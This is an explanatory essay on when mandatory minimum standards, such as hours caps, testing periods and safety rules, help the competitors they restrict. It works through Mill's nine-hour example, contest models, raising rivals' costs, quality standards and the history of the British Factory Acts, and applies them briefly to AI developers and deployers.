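# When mandatory minimum standards help those they restrict in competitive AI deployment

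## What does it mean for a rule to help those it restricts?

A mandatory minimum standard is a legal rule that sets the least protection, rest, testing or pay every competitor must provide. Factory laws and minimum wages are familiar examples, and governments are now debating similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have long recognised that such a rule can sometimes help the people and firms it covers, even though it takes options away from them. Competitors sometimes do what none of them wants because each fears losing ground to the rest, and a rule that restricts them all can then leave them better off.

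The English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill illustrated the exception in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) with the length of the factory day. He supposed that all the workers would gain if the day fell from ten hours to nine, because they would earn as much, or nearly as much, for the shorter day. But he argued that no worker could safely go first, because a man who refused to work more than nine hours while others worked ten would either find no employment or lose a tenth of his wages. Even if he was convinced that shorter hours were good for his class, he would have every reason not to set the example.

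Mill used the nine-hours law to illustrate an argument that he also applied to the criminal law. Everyone gains if nobody steals, but no one gains by being the only person who refrains. He was not recommending a nine-hours law. He left open whether wages would really hold up, said that nobody in Britain had ever demanded such a law, and added that he would not support one in the circumstances of his time.

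### Why each worker chooses ten hours

The figures in the table are invented to make the logic easier to follow. Each one is the value of a working day to one worker, counting both wages and free time.

| | All the others work nine hours | All the others work ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| **This worker works nine hours** | 10 | 5 |
| **This worker works ten hours** | 11 | 8 |

If the others work nine hours, this worker gets 10 by also working nine and 11 by working ten. If the others work ten, he gets 5 by working nine and 8 by working ten. Ten hours is the better choice either way. Every worker faces the same table, so they all work ten hours and get 8 each, though each would get 10 if they all worked nine.

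This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a choice they could make together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* contrasts it with a coordination problem, such as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different churches. The friends lack only information, whereas Mill's workers could know all of one another's wishes and still work ten hours.

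Promising to work nine hours does not solve the workers' problem, because a worker whose colleagues all keep the promise still gets 11 by breaking it and only 10 by keeping it. Mill pointed out that a worker who broke a general agreement would collect "ten hours' wages for nine hours' work, and an hour's wages besides". Suppose, for simplicity, that payoffs fall linearly as more workers defect. When four-fifths of the others keep their word, a nine-hour worker gets 9 and a ten-hour worker 10.4. When only half do, the figures are 7.5 and 9.5, and the nine-hour worker is worse off than before the agreement. Each defection increases how much the remaining nine-hour workers lose by keeping their word. Eventually everyone works ten hours and gets 8 again. As Mill foresaw, even the first to defect then work the long day for no more than they earned at the start.

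Mill did not think this collapse inevitable. If only a few people preferred to work longer and earn more, he saw no harm in letting them. He would have liked short hours to spread by custom, with everyone free to deviate, but he doubted the custom would last unless public opinion enforced it about as severely as a law would. Some groups, especially small ones, manage without legal force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher David Hume's observation that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand people could not. It also describes how the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that look after common resources without state regulation or private ownership. The argument for a law therefore needs some evidence that custom and agreement have failed, or would fail, in the trade concerned.

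A legal penalty works by making the tenth hour less worthwhile. If the others stop at nine hours, a worker does better to stop too once his expected loss from fines for staying exceeds 1. If the others all work ten, the expected loss has to exceed 3. An expected loss of 2 could therefore keep workers obeying the rule once more than half of them did, but it could not get them to start. The expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if inspectors punish one violation in ten, a fine of 20 gives an expected loss of 2. Inspectors and courts also cost money. In this example, each worker could contribute up to 2 towards them before the shorter day stopped being worthwhile.

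In the table, the advantage of working the longer day shrinks from 3 to 1 as more of the others stop at nine hours, whereas Mill expected the advantage of breaking the rule to grow as more people kept to it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) showed in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that both patterns fit the same basic dilemma. If the advantage shrinks, a modest penalty can sustain a rule that most people already follow, but if it grows, the temptation to break the rule is greatest when nearly everyone complies.

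### Two other arguments for the same laws

Laws that limit competitors often have purposes other than helping them, such as protecting third parties, and the case for such laws is easy to confuse with Mill's argument. The economist W. Stanley Jevons, in *The State in Relation to Labour* (1882), described an old custom of the Forest of Dean that required the owner of an abandoned coal pit to cover it. The custom protected neighbours from falling in, so nobody had to show that pit owners gained by it. Mill treats limits on children's working hours similarly, because a child cannot judge for himself and a parent may misuse the power to judge for him.

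The other purpose is to override people's judgment of their own good, which philosophers call paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin discussed a law that forbids employees to work more than forty hours a week. Critics call it paternalistic, arguing that employees who wanted shorter hours could agree on them among themselves. Dworkin answered with Mill's argument that workers may all want the limit but need the law because no private agreement would hold. He accepted that some laws limiting hours do have paternalistic motives.

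Mill's argument supports some helmet rules better than others. Dworkin listed compulsory helmets for motorcyclists among his examples of paternalism, and Mill's argument gives them little support, since a rider without a helmet gains no advantage over other riders. In hockey, however, many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, according to a 1969 *Newsweek* report with which Schelling began his paper. One player called it foolish to play without a helmet, but admitted that he did so because the others did, and said that everyone would wear one if the league required it. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players who choose to skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

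What people do individually can therefore be a poor guide to the rule they would choose for everyone. Jevons overlooked this when he argued against limiting men's hours. He observed that trade unions kept pressing for a shorter day while individual workmen would take overtime for a moderate inducement, and he concluded that the law should not interfere. But Mill's workers, who would want a nine-hour day for everyone, would also work a tenth hour when somebody offered it. Men who simply preferred the money would do the same, so accepting overtime doesn't show whether workers want the limit. A secret vote on a rule that binds everybody would be better evidence.

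Jevons had a stronger objection. He argued that working an hour less each day would reduce output and leave machinery idle, and that it was a fallacy to think workers could make up the loss at their employers' expense. If he was right, the 10 in the table is too high and there may be no dilemma. Mill had already conceded this possibility, calling it "a question of fact, not of principle" whether a trade could shorten its hours without lowering wages or losing markets.

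### Who has to gain

A rule helps those it restricts if each party ends up better off, in its own judgment, than it would have been without the rule. Many rules will fail this demanding test because they help some of the parties they restrict and harm the rest.

A rule helps those it restricts if they are better off than they would be if nobody had the rule. A worker under a nine-hours law might prefer a personal exemption, which would be worth 11 to him, but the relevant comparison is the 8 he would get without the law. Comparing his position with the year before the law could mislead, because the trade might have been growing or shrinking anyway. The table treats all workers as alike, but a worker who values the tenth hour's pay above the free time is worse off under the limit even if he keeps his job.

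A firm that closes because of the rule, a worker who loses his job because of it, and a newcomer it keeps out of the market all still count as restricted parties. Their outcome under the rule is whatever they can get elsewhere.

A rule can raise the average outcome while harming everyone it restricts. Suppose that the nine-hours law reaches only half the workers. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, those under the law get 7.5 and those outside it get 9.5. The average rises from 8 to 8.5, but every worker under the law is worse off than before. Schelling likewise noted that the total can rise while some people do worse than they would have done with no restraint at all. Whether a rule helps those it restricts therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning the share of actual and potential competitors that the rule reaches and that the authorities hold to it.

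An average taken over only the surviving firms is an even worse measure. Suppose eight firms earn 9 each and two earn 4 each, so the average profit is 8. A new safety rule closes the two weaker firms and cuts the others' profits to 8.5 each. The average rises from 8 to 8.5, even though all ten firms are worse off.

If the eight survivors earn 10 instead, they have gained, but perhaps only because they took over the customers of the two that closed. That would be a gain from exclusion, which comes when the rule drives rivals out or keeps them from entering. A gain from shared restraint comes when the rule holds rivals to the same limit and all stay in the market, as in Mill's example. The survivors' profits do not show which kind of gain this is. Finding out requires knowing what happened to the firms that left and where their customers went.

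A rule can help those it restricts and still be a bad rule. Schelling noted in a footnote that the people who solve a collective-action problem may be racketeers enforcing silence or conspirators organising a monopoly. A law that made every producer sell less at a higher price might benefit all of them at the expense of their customers.

### Hours caps, testing periods and safety minimums

Rules about AI can restrict several kinds of party. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and a law might require them to test a model before release. Deployers are firms that use AI systems in their own work or products, and a law might require them to keep a person in charge of certain decisions. Workers also compete with one another, and a rule might limit their hours or the tasks they may give to a machine. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step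 tasks with little human direction, and a rule might limit how fast they act or how many may act at once. When a rule restricts an agent, the gain or loss that counts is ordinarily that of the person or firm the agent works for.

Whether a rule helps those it restricts has to be assessed separately for each group. If a testing rule binds developers and gives deployers more reliable products, it protects third parties. It helps those it restricts only if the developers also gain.

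These rules look different, but each sets a minimum for some form of protection, and in doing so sets a maximum for something else. For example, Jevons explained that a British factory statute of 1850 limited the working day to the hours between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and set aside an hour and a half for meals, which left at most ten and a half hours for work. One could call this a minimum of rest or a maximum of labour.

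A mandatory testing period limits how often a developer can release models. A developer that takes six months to build each model, and starts the next only after releasing the last, can release one every six months. If the law requires three months of testing before each release, it can release one every nine months at best. A safety minimum likewise limits how much a competitor can save by going without protection. Jevons gave the example of fencing dangerous machinery, which took only a few bars of wood or iron, yet hardly any owner paid for it before the law required it. Once every mill must have the fence, no owner can undercut another by leaving it out.

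The burdens these rules impose can still differ a good deal. Under an hours cap, a competitor mostly gives up the activity itself, the tenth hour of work and its pay. A fence lets the mill run as long as before, so nearly all of the burden is compliance cost, the expense of meeting the standard. That expense need not grow with the size of the business. If a required safety test costs the same for a small developer as for a large one, it takes a bigger share of the small developer's revenue.

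## When do all competitors gain from a common limit, and when are some driven out?

Mill's workers were all alike, and going home an hour earlier cost them only the hour's pay. Meeting a standard, however, may cost one firm far more than another. A small model can help show when a common limit still leaves all the firms better off. In this model, which economists call a contest, several competitors spend money or effort to win a larger share of a prize, and none can take back what it spent. *The theory of contests* (Corchón) surveys the large literature on such models.

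### Four firms and a cap on effort

Four identical firms share a market worth 100 a year. They compete through effort, which means anything that wins customers from rivals, such as advertising, overtime or rushing a product to market. Each unit of effort costs 1, and each firm's share of sales equals its share of the total effort. If all four make the same effort, each sells 25, however large or small that effort is.

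Suppose each of four firms spends 5 on effort and keeps 20. If one firm doubled its effort to 10, it would account for 10 of the 25 total units, so it would sell 40 and keep 30. The others have the same reason to spend more, so all four raise their effort until one more unit would add only 1 to a firm's sales, which happens when each spends 18.75. Each firm still sells 25 but now keeps only 6.25.

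The same reasoning gives a general formula. In a market worth *V* with *n* firms, a firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y* earns

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more unit of effort brings a firm extra sales of *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², and the firm stops adding effort when this equals the unit's cost of 1. If all the firms spend the same, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1 and each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Since each sells *V*/*n*, it keeps *V*/*n*².

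If a law caps each firm's effort at 5, each firm sells 25, spends 5 and keeps 20, more than three times as much as before. The cap is binding, meaning that it changes what firms do, because at an effort of 5 one more unit would still bring in 3.75. Any cap below 18.75 would bind. If one firm could ignore the cap while the others obeyed it, that firm would spend 23.7 and keep 37.5, so a voluntary promise to stop at 5 would be hard to keep.

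Without the cap, the four firms spend three-quarters of the market's value competing for it, and the formula gives the same fraction for a market of any size. This assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) also considers a contest in which costs rise with the square of effort. In that contest, competitors spend a larger fraction of a larger award, and above a certain award size they spend more in total than all the awards are worth. If each extra hour of work is harder than the last, competitors may therefore gain most from a limit when the stakes are high.

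### When compliance is expensive for one firm

Suppose the law also requires new equipment, which costs 5 for three of the firms but 22 for the fourth, which has an older plant. The fourth firm would keep 20 without this cost but lose 2 with it, so it leaves. The other three now sell 33.33 each, spend 5 on effort and 5 on equipment, and keep 23.33. The cap still binds them, since three unrestricted firms would spend 22.22 each on effort.

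| | Each of the three firms | The fourth firm |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| **Rule, if the fourth firm stayed** | 15.00 | −2.00 |
| **Rule, after the fourth firm leaves** | 23.33 | 0.00 |

The three survivors each gain 17.08, which can be split into two parts using the middle row of the table. Each would have gained 8.75 from shared restraint if the fourth firm had stayed, even after paying for equipment. The other 8.33 is a gain from exclusion, because it comes from taking over the fourth firm's customers. To make the same split in a real market, an investigator would have to estimate what the survivors would have earned if they had kept only their old shares.

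The fourth firm loses the 6.25 it used to earn, or somewhat less if its owners can invest their money elsewhere. The surviving firms gain 51.25 in total, which is more than enough to compensate it. If they did, the rule would help every firm it restricted, but the rule doesn't require them to.

Counting only closures would miss the firms that lose but stay in business. If compliance cost the fourth firm 15, it would keep 5 and stay open, but be worse off than without the rule. It gains only if compliance costs it less than 13.75. If the cost is between 13.75 and 20, it stays but loses, and if the cost is above 20, it leaves.

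### What the buyers lose

The cap on its own cuts the four firms' total effort from 75 to 20 and raises their combined profit from 25 to 80. How this affects buyers depends on what the effort did for them. If the effort was advertising that cancelled out between firms, the buyers lose nothing. If it consisted of rebates, the buyers lose the 55 that the firms gain. If each unit of effort improved service by an amount worth 2 to the buyers, they lose 110, twice what the firms gain.

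When effort means lower prices or better service, the limit works as a cartel, an arrangement in which sellers agree to compete less at their customers' expense. The law also enforces the limit, which private cartels find difficult to do themselves. The firms would want too strict a limit. Each keeps 25 minus the cap, so all four would always prefer a lower cap, however much buyers valued the effort.

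A rule can raise every seller's profit even when there is no wasted effort to eliminate. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that higher costs can increase a whole industry's profits if barriers keep new firms out. This can happen when buyers do not cut their purchases much and the rule adds more to the cost of the last unit than to the average cost per unit. The price tends to follow the cost of the last unit, so it can rise by more than the average cost.

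A simple example, similar to one that Salop and Scheffman later gave, shows how. A large firm with no production costs competes with many small firms that can supply any amount at a cost of 1 per unit. At a price of *p*, buyers want 11 − *p* units. The large firm cannot charge more than 1, so it sells 10 units and earns 10, while the small firms earn nothing. A new regulation makes each additional unit more expensive for the small firms to produce than the last, so they supply only *p* − 1 units. The large firm now earns the most by charging 3. It sells 6 units and earns 18, while the small firms together sell 2 units and earn 2. Every seller gains from a rule that only raised costs, and buyers pay three times the old price. Salop and Scheffman remarked in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986) that when rivals' profits rise too, "collusive" may be a better word for the conduct than "predatory".

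### Long hours as a signal

In the four-firm market, effort wins customers. Workers may also put in long hours to show an employer what kind of worker they are, which gives them another reason to want a common limit. The standard analysis goes back to George Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976).

Suppose that keen workers are worth 100 to an employer and other workers 60, but the employer can see only who stays late. Staying late produces nothing extra. Keen workers value the rest and free time they lose by staying at 15, while the others value it at 45. If the employer pays 100 to those who stay late and 60 to those who do not, keen workers stay and end up with 85. The others would end up with 55 if they stayed, so they go home and take the 60. The employer learns who is keen, but the keen workers' late evenings serve no other purpose.

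Now a law requires everyone to go home on time, and the employer pays every worker the average of what they are all worth. If three-quarters of the workers are keen, the average is 90 and both groups gain. If only half are keen, the average is 80, and the keen workers get less than the 85 they had before. In this example, everyone gains only if more than five-eighths of the workers are keen. The other workers gain in any case, because going home on time no longer lowers their pay.

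An employer would struggle to introduce the shorter day alone. If it offered ordinary pay for short hours while others still used long hours as a test of keenness, it would attract mainly the less keen workers. A law that covered every employer would remove that difficulty, unless workers found another burdensome way to show they were keen, such as unrecorded work at home.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied the idea to large law firms. Partners in these firms share the firm's income, so each partner wants the others to be hard workers. They therefore look for that trait in associates, the junior lawyers from whom they choose new partners, and judge it largely by the hours an associate bills to clients. Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, describe the model behind this argument. Associates receive a fixed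 salary and later buy shares in the firm from retiring partners. Those shares sell for more if the buyers are productive, so partners want to recruit associates who find hard work easy. Each firm sets an hours requirement that attracts the kind of associate it wants, and associates at every firm end up working longer than is efficient. Partners work too little, because each must share the proceeds of any extra effort.

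Landers and colleagues found support for this account in data they collected from two large law firms. Other surveys also fit it, though they are weaker evidence. In an online survey reported in ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2 percent of 2,377 associates said they would have accepted lower pay for a lower billable-hours requirement. The survey was unscientific, and associates unhappy with their hours may have been the most likely to answer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*, more than half of the associates in a separate survey of the youngest generation would trade part of their salary for fewer billable hours. By contrast, Shank (1986) found that only 8 percent of American employees in May 1985 would have chosen to work fewer hours for proportionately less money, while about a quarter wanted more of both. Associates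 do seem unusually keen to work less, but their unusually long hours and high salaries might explain this without any rat race.

Barlevy and Neal explain the long hours differently. In their model, neither the firm nor the associates know at first who would make a good partner, and the firm finds out by giving associates a great deal of work. The talent this reveals is valuable enough to justify the burden of the long hours. If this is right, a limit on hours would leave firms with fewer good partners, and it might not help associates either.

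As evidence for the audition account, Barlevy and Neal point to lawyers with about ten years' experience who leave private law firms or give up the path to partnership. These lawyers cut their hours substantially, even though their hourly pay often rises. But a lawyer who worked late only to look keen would also stop once there was no promotion to win, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. The two explanations differ more clearly on what would happen if every firm cut associates' hours together. Under the rat-race account, firms would mainly lose a way to tell who was keen, whereas under the audition account they would also discover fewer people able to do a partner's job.

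### Quality that buyers cannot see

A common limit can also help sellers when customers cannot judge quality before they buy. Suppose a careful repair costs a garage 60 and is worth 100 to a customer, while a careless one costs 30 and is worth 40. Customers cannot tell which they will get, so they pay what the average repair is worth. Each of the many garages barely affects that average, but saves 30 on each repair by being careless. If they all choose to be careless for this reason, the price falls to 40 and each garage keeps 10 per repair. A law that required careful repairs would raise the price to 100 and leave each garage with 40 per repair. Customers would still get what they paid for, and no garage would have to close.

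Reputation may solve the problem without a law. If customers leave a garage that cheats them, it will stay honest as long as their future business is worth more than the 30 it could save by cheating today. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a margin of slightly over 3 on each future year's repair is enough. But competing garages may cut their prices until that margin disappears. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, showed formally how such competition can eliminate the extra profit that makes high quality worthwhile. Kranton argued that industry associations may therefore help to sustain quality, and noted that some in Europe can limit entry, set standards and punish members who break them.

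*Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) likewise found that sellers may want to set and enforce quality standards themselves. They have less incentive to do so when the group is larger or when checking on members is more expensive. Legal standards can therefore add more in large trades where poor work is hard to detect.

In the garage example, every seller can do good work. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, lemons and licensing* (1979) instead studies markets where sellers differ in quality and the better ones can earn more elsewhere. For example, three practitioners might offer services worth 100, 80 and 30 to a customer when they could earn 75, 60 and 20 in other work. If all three practise, customers pay the average of 70, and the best practitioner leaves to earn 75. The average then falls to 55, so the second leaves too, and only the worst remains, charging 30.

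| What each practitioner earns | No rule | A law bars the worst | A public certificate shows each one's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best practitioner** | 75 (elsewhere) | 90 | 100 |
| **Second practitioner** | 60 (elsewhere) | 90 | 80 |
| **Worst practitioner** | 30 | 20 (elsewhere) | 30 |

A minimum standard that bars the worst practitioner brings the other two back into the market, since customers will then pay 90. The two gain from the exclusion, but not at the customers' expense, because customers can now buy good services that nobody was selling before. The excluded practitioner still loses 10. Certification would avoid that loss, because it lets customers pay each practitioner what the service is worth. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing.

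Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example, the best practitioner would want a standard strict enough to bar the second as well, because customers would then pay 100 instead of 90. The second practitioner would go back to earning 60 elsewhere, and customers would lose a service well worth having.

The case for licensing depends on good sellers having good opportunities elsewhere. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, re-examined Leland's model and agreed that hidden quality is a general problem. But he found that licensing is not always desirable if the better sellers have worse opportunities elsewhere. Good sellers then have less reason to leave the market, so there is less for a standard to correct.

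### Raising rivals' costs

Other rules help their supporters only by driving out a competitor, not through shared restraint. Suppose the four original firms compete without a cap, and a new law requires a licence that costs three of them 2 each and the fourth 7. The fourth firm was earning only 6.25, so it leaves. The other three still compete without a cap and now earn 11.11 each, or 9.11 after paying for the licence, which is 2.86 more than before. If the fourth firm had stayed, each of them would have lost 2, so their whole gain comes from its exclusion.

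A firm may support a rule because the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the firm, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman compared this strategy with selling at a loss until a rival goes bankrupt. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not lose money first, and it can profit even if the rivals survive, because firms with higher costs sell less and the price rises. They noted that a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out of the market while costing its supporter almost nothing.

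Salop and Scheffman also worked out when the tactic pays for a dominant firm that competes with many small ones. It is enough that, at the firm's existing output, the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its average cost. If the rule does not change what buyers want, this is the same as

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) / (rise in the dominant firm's average cost) > 1 + *ε*/[(1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ].

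Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, *σ* is the dominant firm's share of the market, and *ε* and *ε*ₛ measure how strongly buyers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and buyers' demand responds to price half as strongly as the rivals' supply does. The right-hand side is then 2, so the dominant firm profits from the rule if it raises the rivals' marginal cost by more than twice as much as it raises the firm's own average cost. The harder it is for buyers to do without the product, the smaller this ratio needs to be.

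A pay standard can raise costs more for some firms than for others. In the Pennington case, an American antitrust dispute, a large coal producer had allegedly persuaded the miners' union to drive up wages. Salop and Scheffman cited an analysis by the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that the industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for the smaller mines, which relied on labour, than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery. The miners who kept their jobs would have welcomed the higher wage, so workers can sincerely support a rule that excludes competitors.

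A rule can have this effect without costing rivals more money. Suppose one of the four firms is twice as efficient as the others, so a unit of effort costs it 0.5 instead of 1. Without any rule, it wins 57 percent of the market and keeps 32.65, while each of the others keeps 2.04. The table compares two possible government rules, a cap of 5 on effort and a compulsory test that costs every firm 3.

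| | The efficient firm keeps | Each of the other three keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 32.65 | 2.04 |
| **Effort cap of 5** | 22.50 | 20.00 |
| **Test costing 3** | 33.00 | 1.00 for two of them, and the third leaves |

The cap helps the three weaker firms and hurts the efficient one, which can no longer use its advantage. The test, which costs each firm 3, does the opposite. None of the weaker firms can afford it while all three remain, so one leaves, and the other two survive on about half of what they had before. The efficient firm gains slightly even after paying for the test.

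Established firms that help to write a standard can therefore benefit from it without asking for special treatment. They can propose a requirement whose fixed cost they can spread over large sales, or one that they already meet. A rule they already meet does not restrict them, so their support for it is no evidence that they gain from restraining themselves.

### When a quality standard increases price competition

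A standard can also hurt a firm that already exceeds it. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that spend money to develop a product of a certain quality and then compete on price. If one firm's product is much better than the other's, they appeal to different buyers and neither has to cut its price very far. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which brings the two products closer in quality and increases price competition. The better firm responds by raising its own quality, but the gap is still smaller than it would be without the standard.

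This lowers the better firm's profit. Whatever quality it chooses, it earns less than before because its rival's product is now closer to its own and the rule hasn't reduced its costs. A textbook version of the model gives an idea of the size of the effect. In it, two firms compete, developing a product of quality *q* costs *q*²/2000, and the amount buyers will pay for each unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

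| | No standard | Minimum quality of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality of the better product** | 253 | 255 |
| **Price of the better product** | 107.7 | 103.7 |
| **Profit of the better firm** | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| **Quality of the other product** | 48 | 60 |
| **Price of the other product** | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| **Profit of the other firm** | 1.53 | 1.44 |

Both firms are worse off under this standard, but buyers gain. The better product improves and becomes cheaper. The other product costs more, but its quality rises proportionally more than its price. Ronnen concluded that a suitably chosen standard improves social welfare, which counts buyers and sellers together, so a rule can be good policy even if it helps none of the firms it restricts.

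The better firm should oppose a mild standard but favour a severe one. If the minimum were 100, the other firm could no longer cover its development costs and would leave. The better firm would then have the market to itself and earn 31.3, more than it earned with no standard.

These results depend on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, considered firms that decide how much to produce and let the market set the price. In that setting, a mild quality standard always reduces total welfare. A regulator would need to know whether Ronnen's model or Valletti's fits an industry better before applying Ronnen's conclusion to it.

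### The conditions for a shared gain, and how to observe them

How much the four firms gain from the cap depends first on whether they are competing for shares of a fixed total. If their effort also attracts new buyers, the cap will shrink the market. Even if total sales fell from 100 to 50, each firm would sell 12.5 and keep 7.5, which is more than the 6.25 it keeps without the cap. The cap would leave the firms worse off if sales fell below 45. Investigators can look for signs of a fixed total in sales figures. If one firm's advertising campaign raises its sales by about as much as its rivals' sales fall, the firms are competing for shares. A market-wide boom or slump can hide this pattern, which makes this one of the harder conditions to check.

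Coverage matters even more in this market. The next table leaves out compliance costs and shows what happens if the cap of 5 applies to only some of the four firms.

| Firms under the cap | Each firm under the cap keeps | Each firm outside it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.25 |
| One | 2.24 | 9.56 |
| Two | 3.54 | 17.19 |
| Three | 7.91 | 37.54 |
| All four | 20.00 | – |

If the cap covers two of the four firms, both do worse than they would without it. If it covers three, they gain a little, but a compliance cost of 2 would cancel the gain. If it covers all four, each can bear a compliance cost of up to 13.75 before the cap leaves it worse off. A regulator can list the firms the law names and inspect whether they comply, but it will find it harder to identify foreign suppliers or new kinds of business that could later take those firms' customers.

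Compliance costs are easier to measure after a rule takes effect, when firms have actual bills. Before then, a regulator has to rely partly on firms' estimates, and firms that oppose the rule have a reason to exaggerate. An average can also hide a firm that the rule would drive out. In the example with new equipment, the average cost was 9.25, well below the 13.75 at which a firm stops gaining, but the fourth firm's cost was 22, and it was driven out.

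Outsiders can only partly observe how similar competitors are. Anyone can compare firms' sales, but it is harder to judge their efficiency, and a highly efficient firm has the most to lose from a cap. It is also hard to tell how much each worker values free time, and a secret vote is again better evidence of this than payroll records.

New firms can eliminate the gain from a cap even when every existing firm stays. Suppose a new firm must earn at least 6 a year to cover its setup costs. Without a cap, a fifth firm would earn only 4, so it stays out. With a cap of 5, firms keep entering until there are nine. Each then earns 6.11, slightly less than the original four earned before the cap. The established firms therefore need some barrier to entry to keep their gain, but the same barrier makes it easier for them to exploit their customers. Business registers count the firms that open and close,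 but not those that would have opened without the rule, which investigators can estimate only by comparing the market with similar ones that have no such rule.

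## What did Britain's factory hours laws do for workers and mill owners?

When Mill published his example of the nine-hour day in 1848, a ten-hour limit was just coming into force in Britain's textile mills. The limit was part of the Factory Acts, a series of laws on hours and safety. Their history is an early test of his argument.

Competition had lengthened the working day in much the way Mill described. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) quotes an 1831 account by the doctor C. Turner Thackrah. Mills allowed an hour for dinner until a manufacturer with orders to fill asked his workers to come back five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and five minutes became ten. Workers then began to eat breakfast beside their machines. The extra time made the goods cheaper, so rivals had to do the same, and Thackrah concluded that no master could shorten the day alone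 without losing money.

Parliament had already limited children's hours in cotton mills, but the Victorian essay *Factory Act Legislation* judged that these early laws had practically no effect. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint visitors to inspect the mills but neglected to do so. A worker who reported his employer could collect half the fine, but was likely to lose his job and find no other in the district.

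### From a limit on hours to a fixed working day

| Act | Whom it restricted | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **1833** | Under-18s in most powered textile mills | No children under 9; 9 hours a day and 48 a week for those under 13; 12 hours a day and 69 a week for those aged 13 to 17; no night work |
| **1844** | Women as well | 12 hours a day for women; usually 6½ hours, plus school, for children aged 8 to 12 |
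| **1847** | Women and those aged 13 to 17 | 11 hours a day at first, then 10 from May 1848 |
| **1850** | The same groups | Work only from 6 to 6 or from 7 to 7, with 1½ hours for meals, and none after 2 p.m. on Saturdays |

The *Factories Act 1833* also created four government inspectors, who could enter a mill whenever it was running, question anyone there under oath and issue binding rules. Fines ranged from £1 to £20, but magistrates were lenient. According to Hutchins and Harrison, owners often profited by overworking children and paying the fine. Around Rochdale, the usual fine was £1, and people called it the "sovereign remedy" after the one-pound coin.

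Owners could still run their machines for as long as they liked if adults tended them. Some sent the under-18s home after twelve hours and kept women working, and in 1843 the inspectors reported women working from 5 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. Owners who kept to twelve hours resented this competition, which Hutchins and Harrison think helped to bring women under the law in 1844.

The Act of 1847 had a similar gap. It cut the hours that women and young people could work, but an owner could still schedule those hours at any time between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. Some owners therefore used relays, sending workers out at different times of day and calling them back later, to keep the machines running. An inspector who found a woman at her machine at seven in the evening could not tell whether she had already worked ten hours. In 1849 Leonard Horner, the inspector for the Manchester area, counted 114 mills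 that used relays, mostly from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. A visitor to one mill found 335 women and young people on this system. Their ten hours of work were spread over more than thirteen, and some lived two miles away, so they could do little with an hour off in the middle of the day.

Many magistrates, some of them mill owners, refused to convict, and the Home Secretary advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays alone. Owners who obeyed the ten-hour limit complained to Horner that they could not compete with those who did not. Horner took a test case to the Court of Exchequer, which ruled that the wording of the law did not forbid relays.

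Parliament ended the practice in 1850 by fixing the times at which work could start and finish, so an inspector needed only to know the time to tell whether a mill was breaking the law. In return, the campaigners had to accept two more hours of work a week than the 1847 Act allowed. The new rule left out children under 13, and 257 mills kept some of them on to help the men after the women had gone home, until Parliament closed that gap in 1853. Some owners then made their workers start a few minutes early, finish a few minutes late, and work through part of every meal break, which could add up to an extra month's work a year.

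### Senior's last hour

The Oxford economist Nassau Senior predicted in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837) that a ten-hour day would ruin the mills. He argued that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the day.

Senior imagined a mill with £80,000 invested in buildings and machinery and £20,000 in cotton and wages. It ran for an average of eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, and made goods worth £115,000 a year, or £5,000 for each half-hour of the working day. He said that the first twenty half-hours replaced the £100,000 of capital, the next covered £5,000 of wear and tear, and the last two produced the £10,000 of net profit, so closing an hour earlier would eliminate the profit.

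Senior overlooked that a mill working fewer hours also uses less cotton. The £100,000 he deducted makes sense only as a year's spending on cotton and wages, since he assumed that the mill spent and recovered its £20,000 about five times a year. If the mill closed an hour earlier, it would lose £10,000 of output but spend about £8,700 less, provided wages fell in line with hours. Its profit would fall from £10,000 to £8,700.

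If the mill paid a full day's wages for the shorter day, it would lose more profit, but not all of it. Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* gives the example of a spinning mill where cotton cost more than six times as much as wages. At that ratio, Senior's mill would keep about £7,500 of its profit, and it would have to close about four hours earlier to lose it all.

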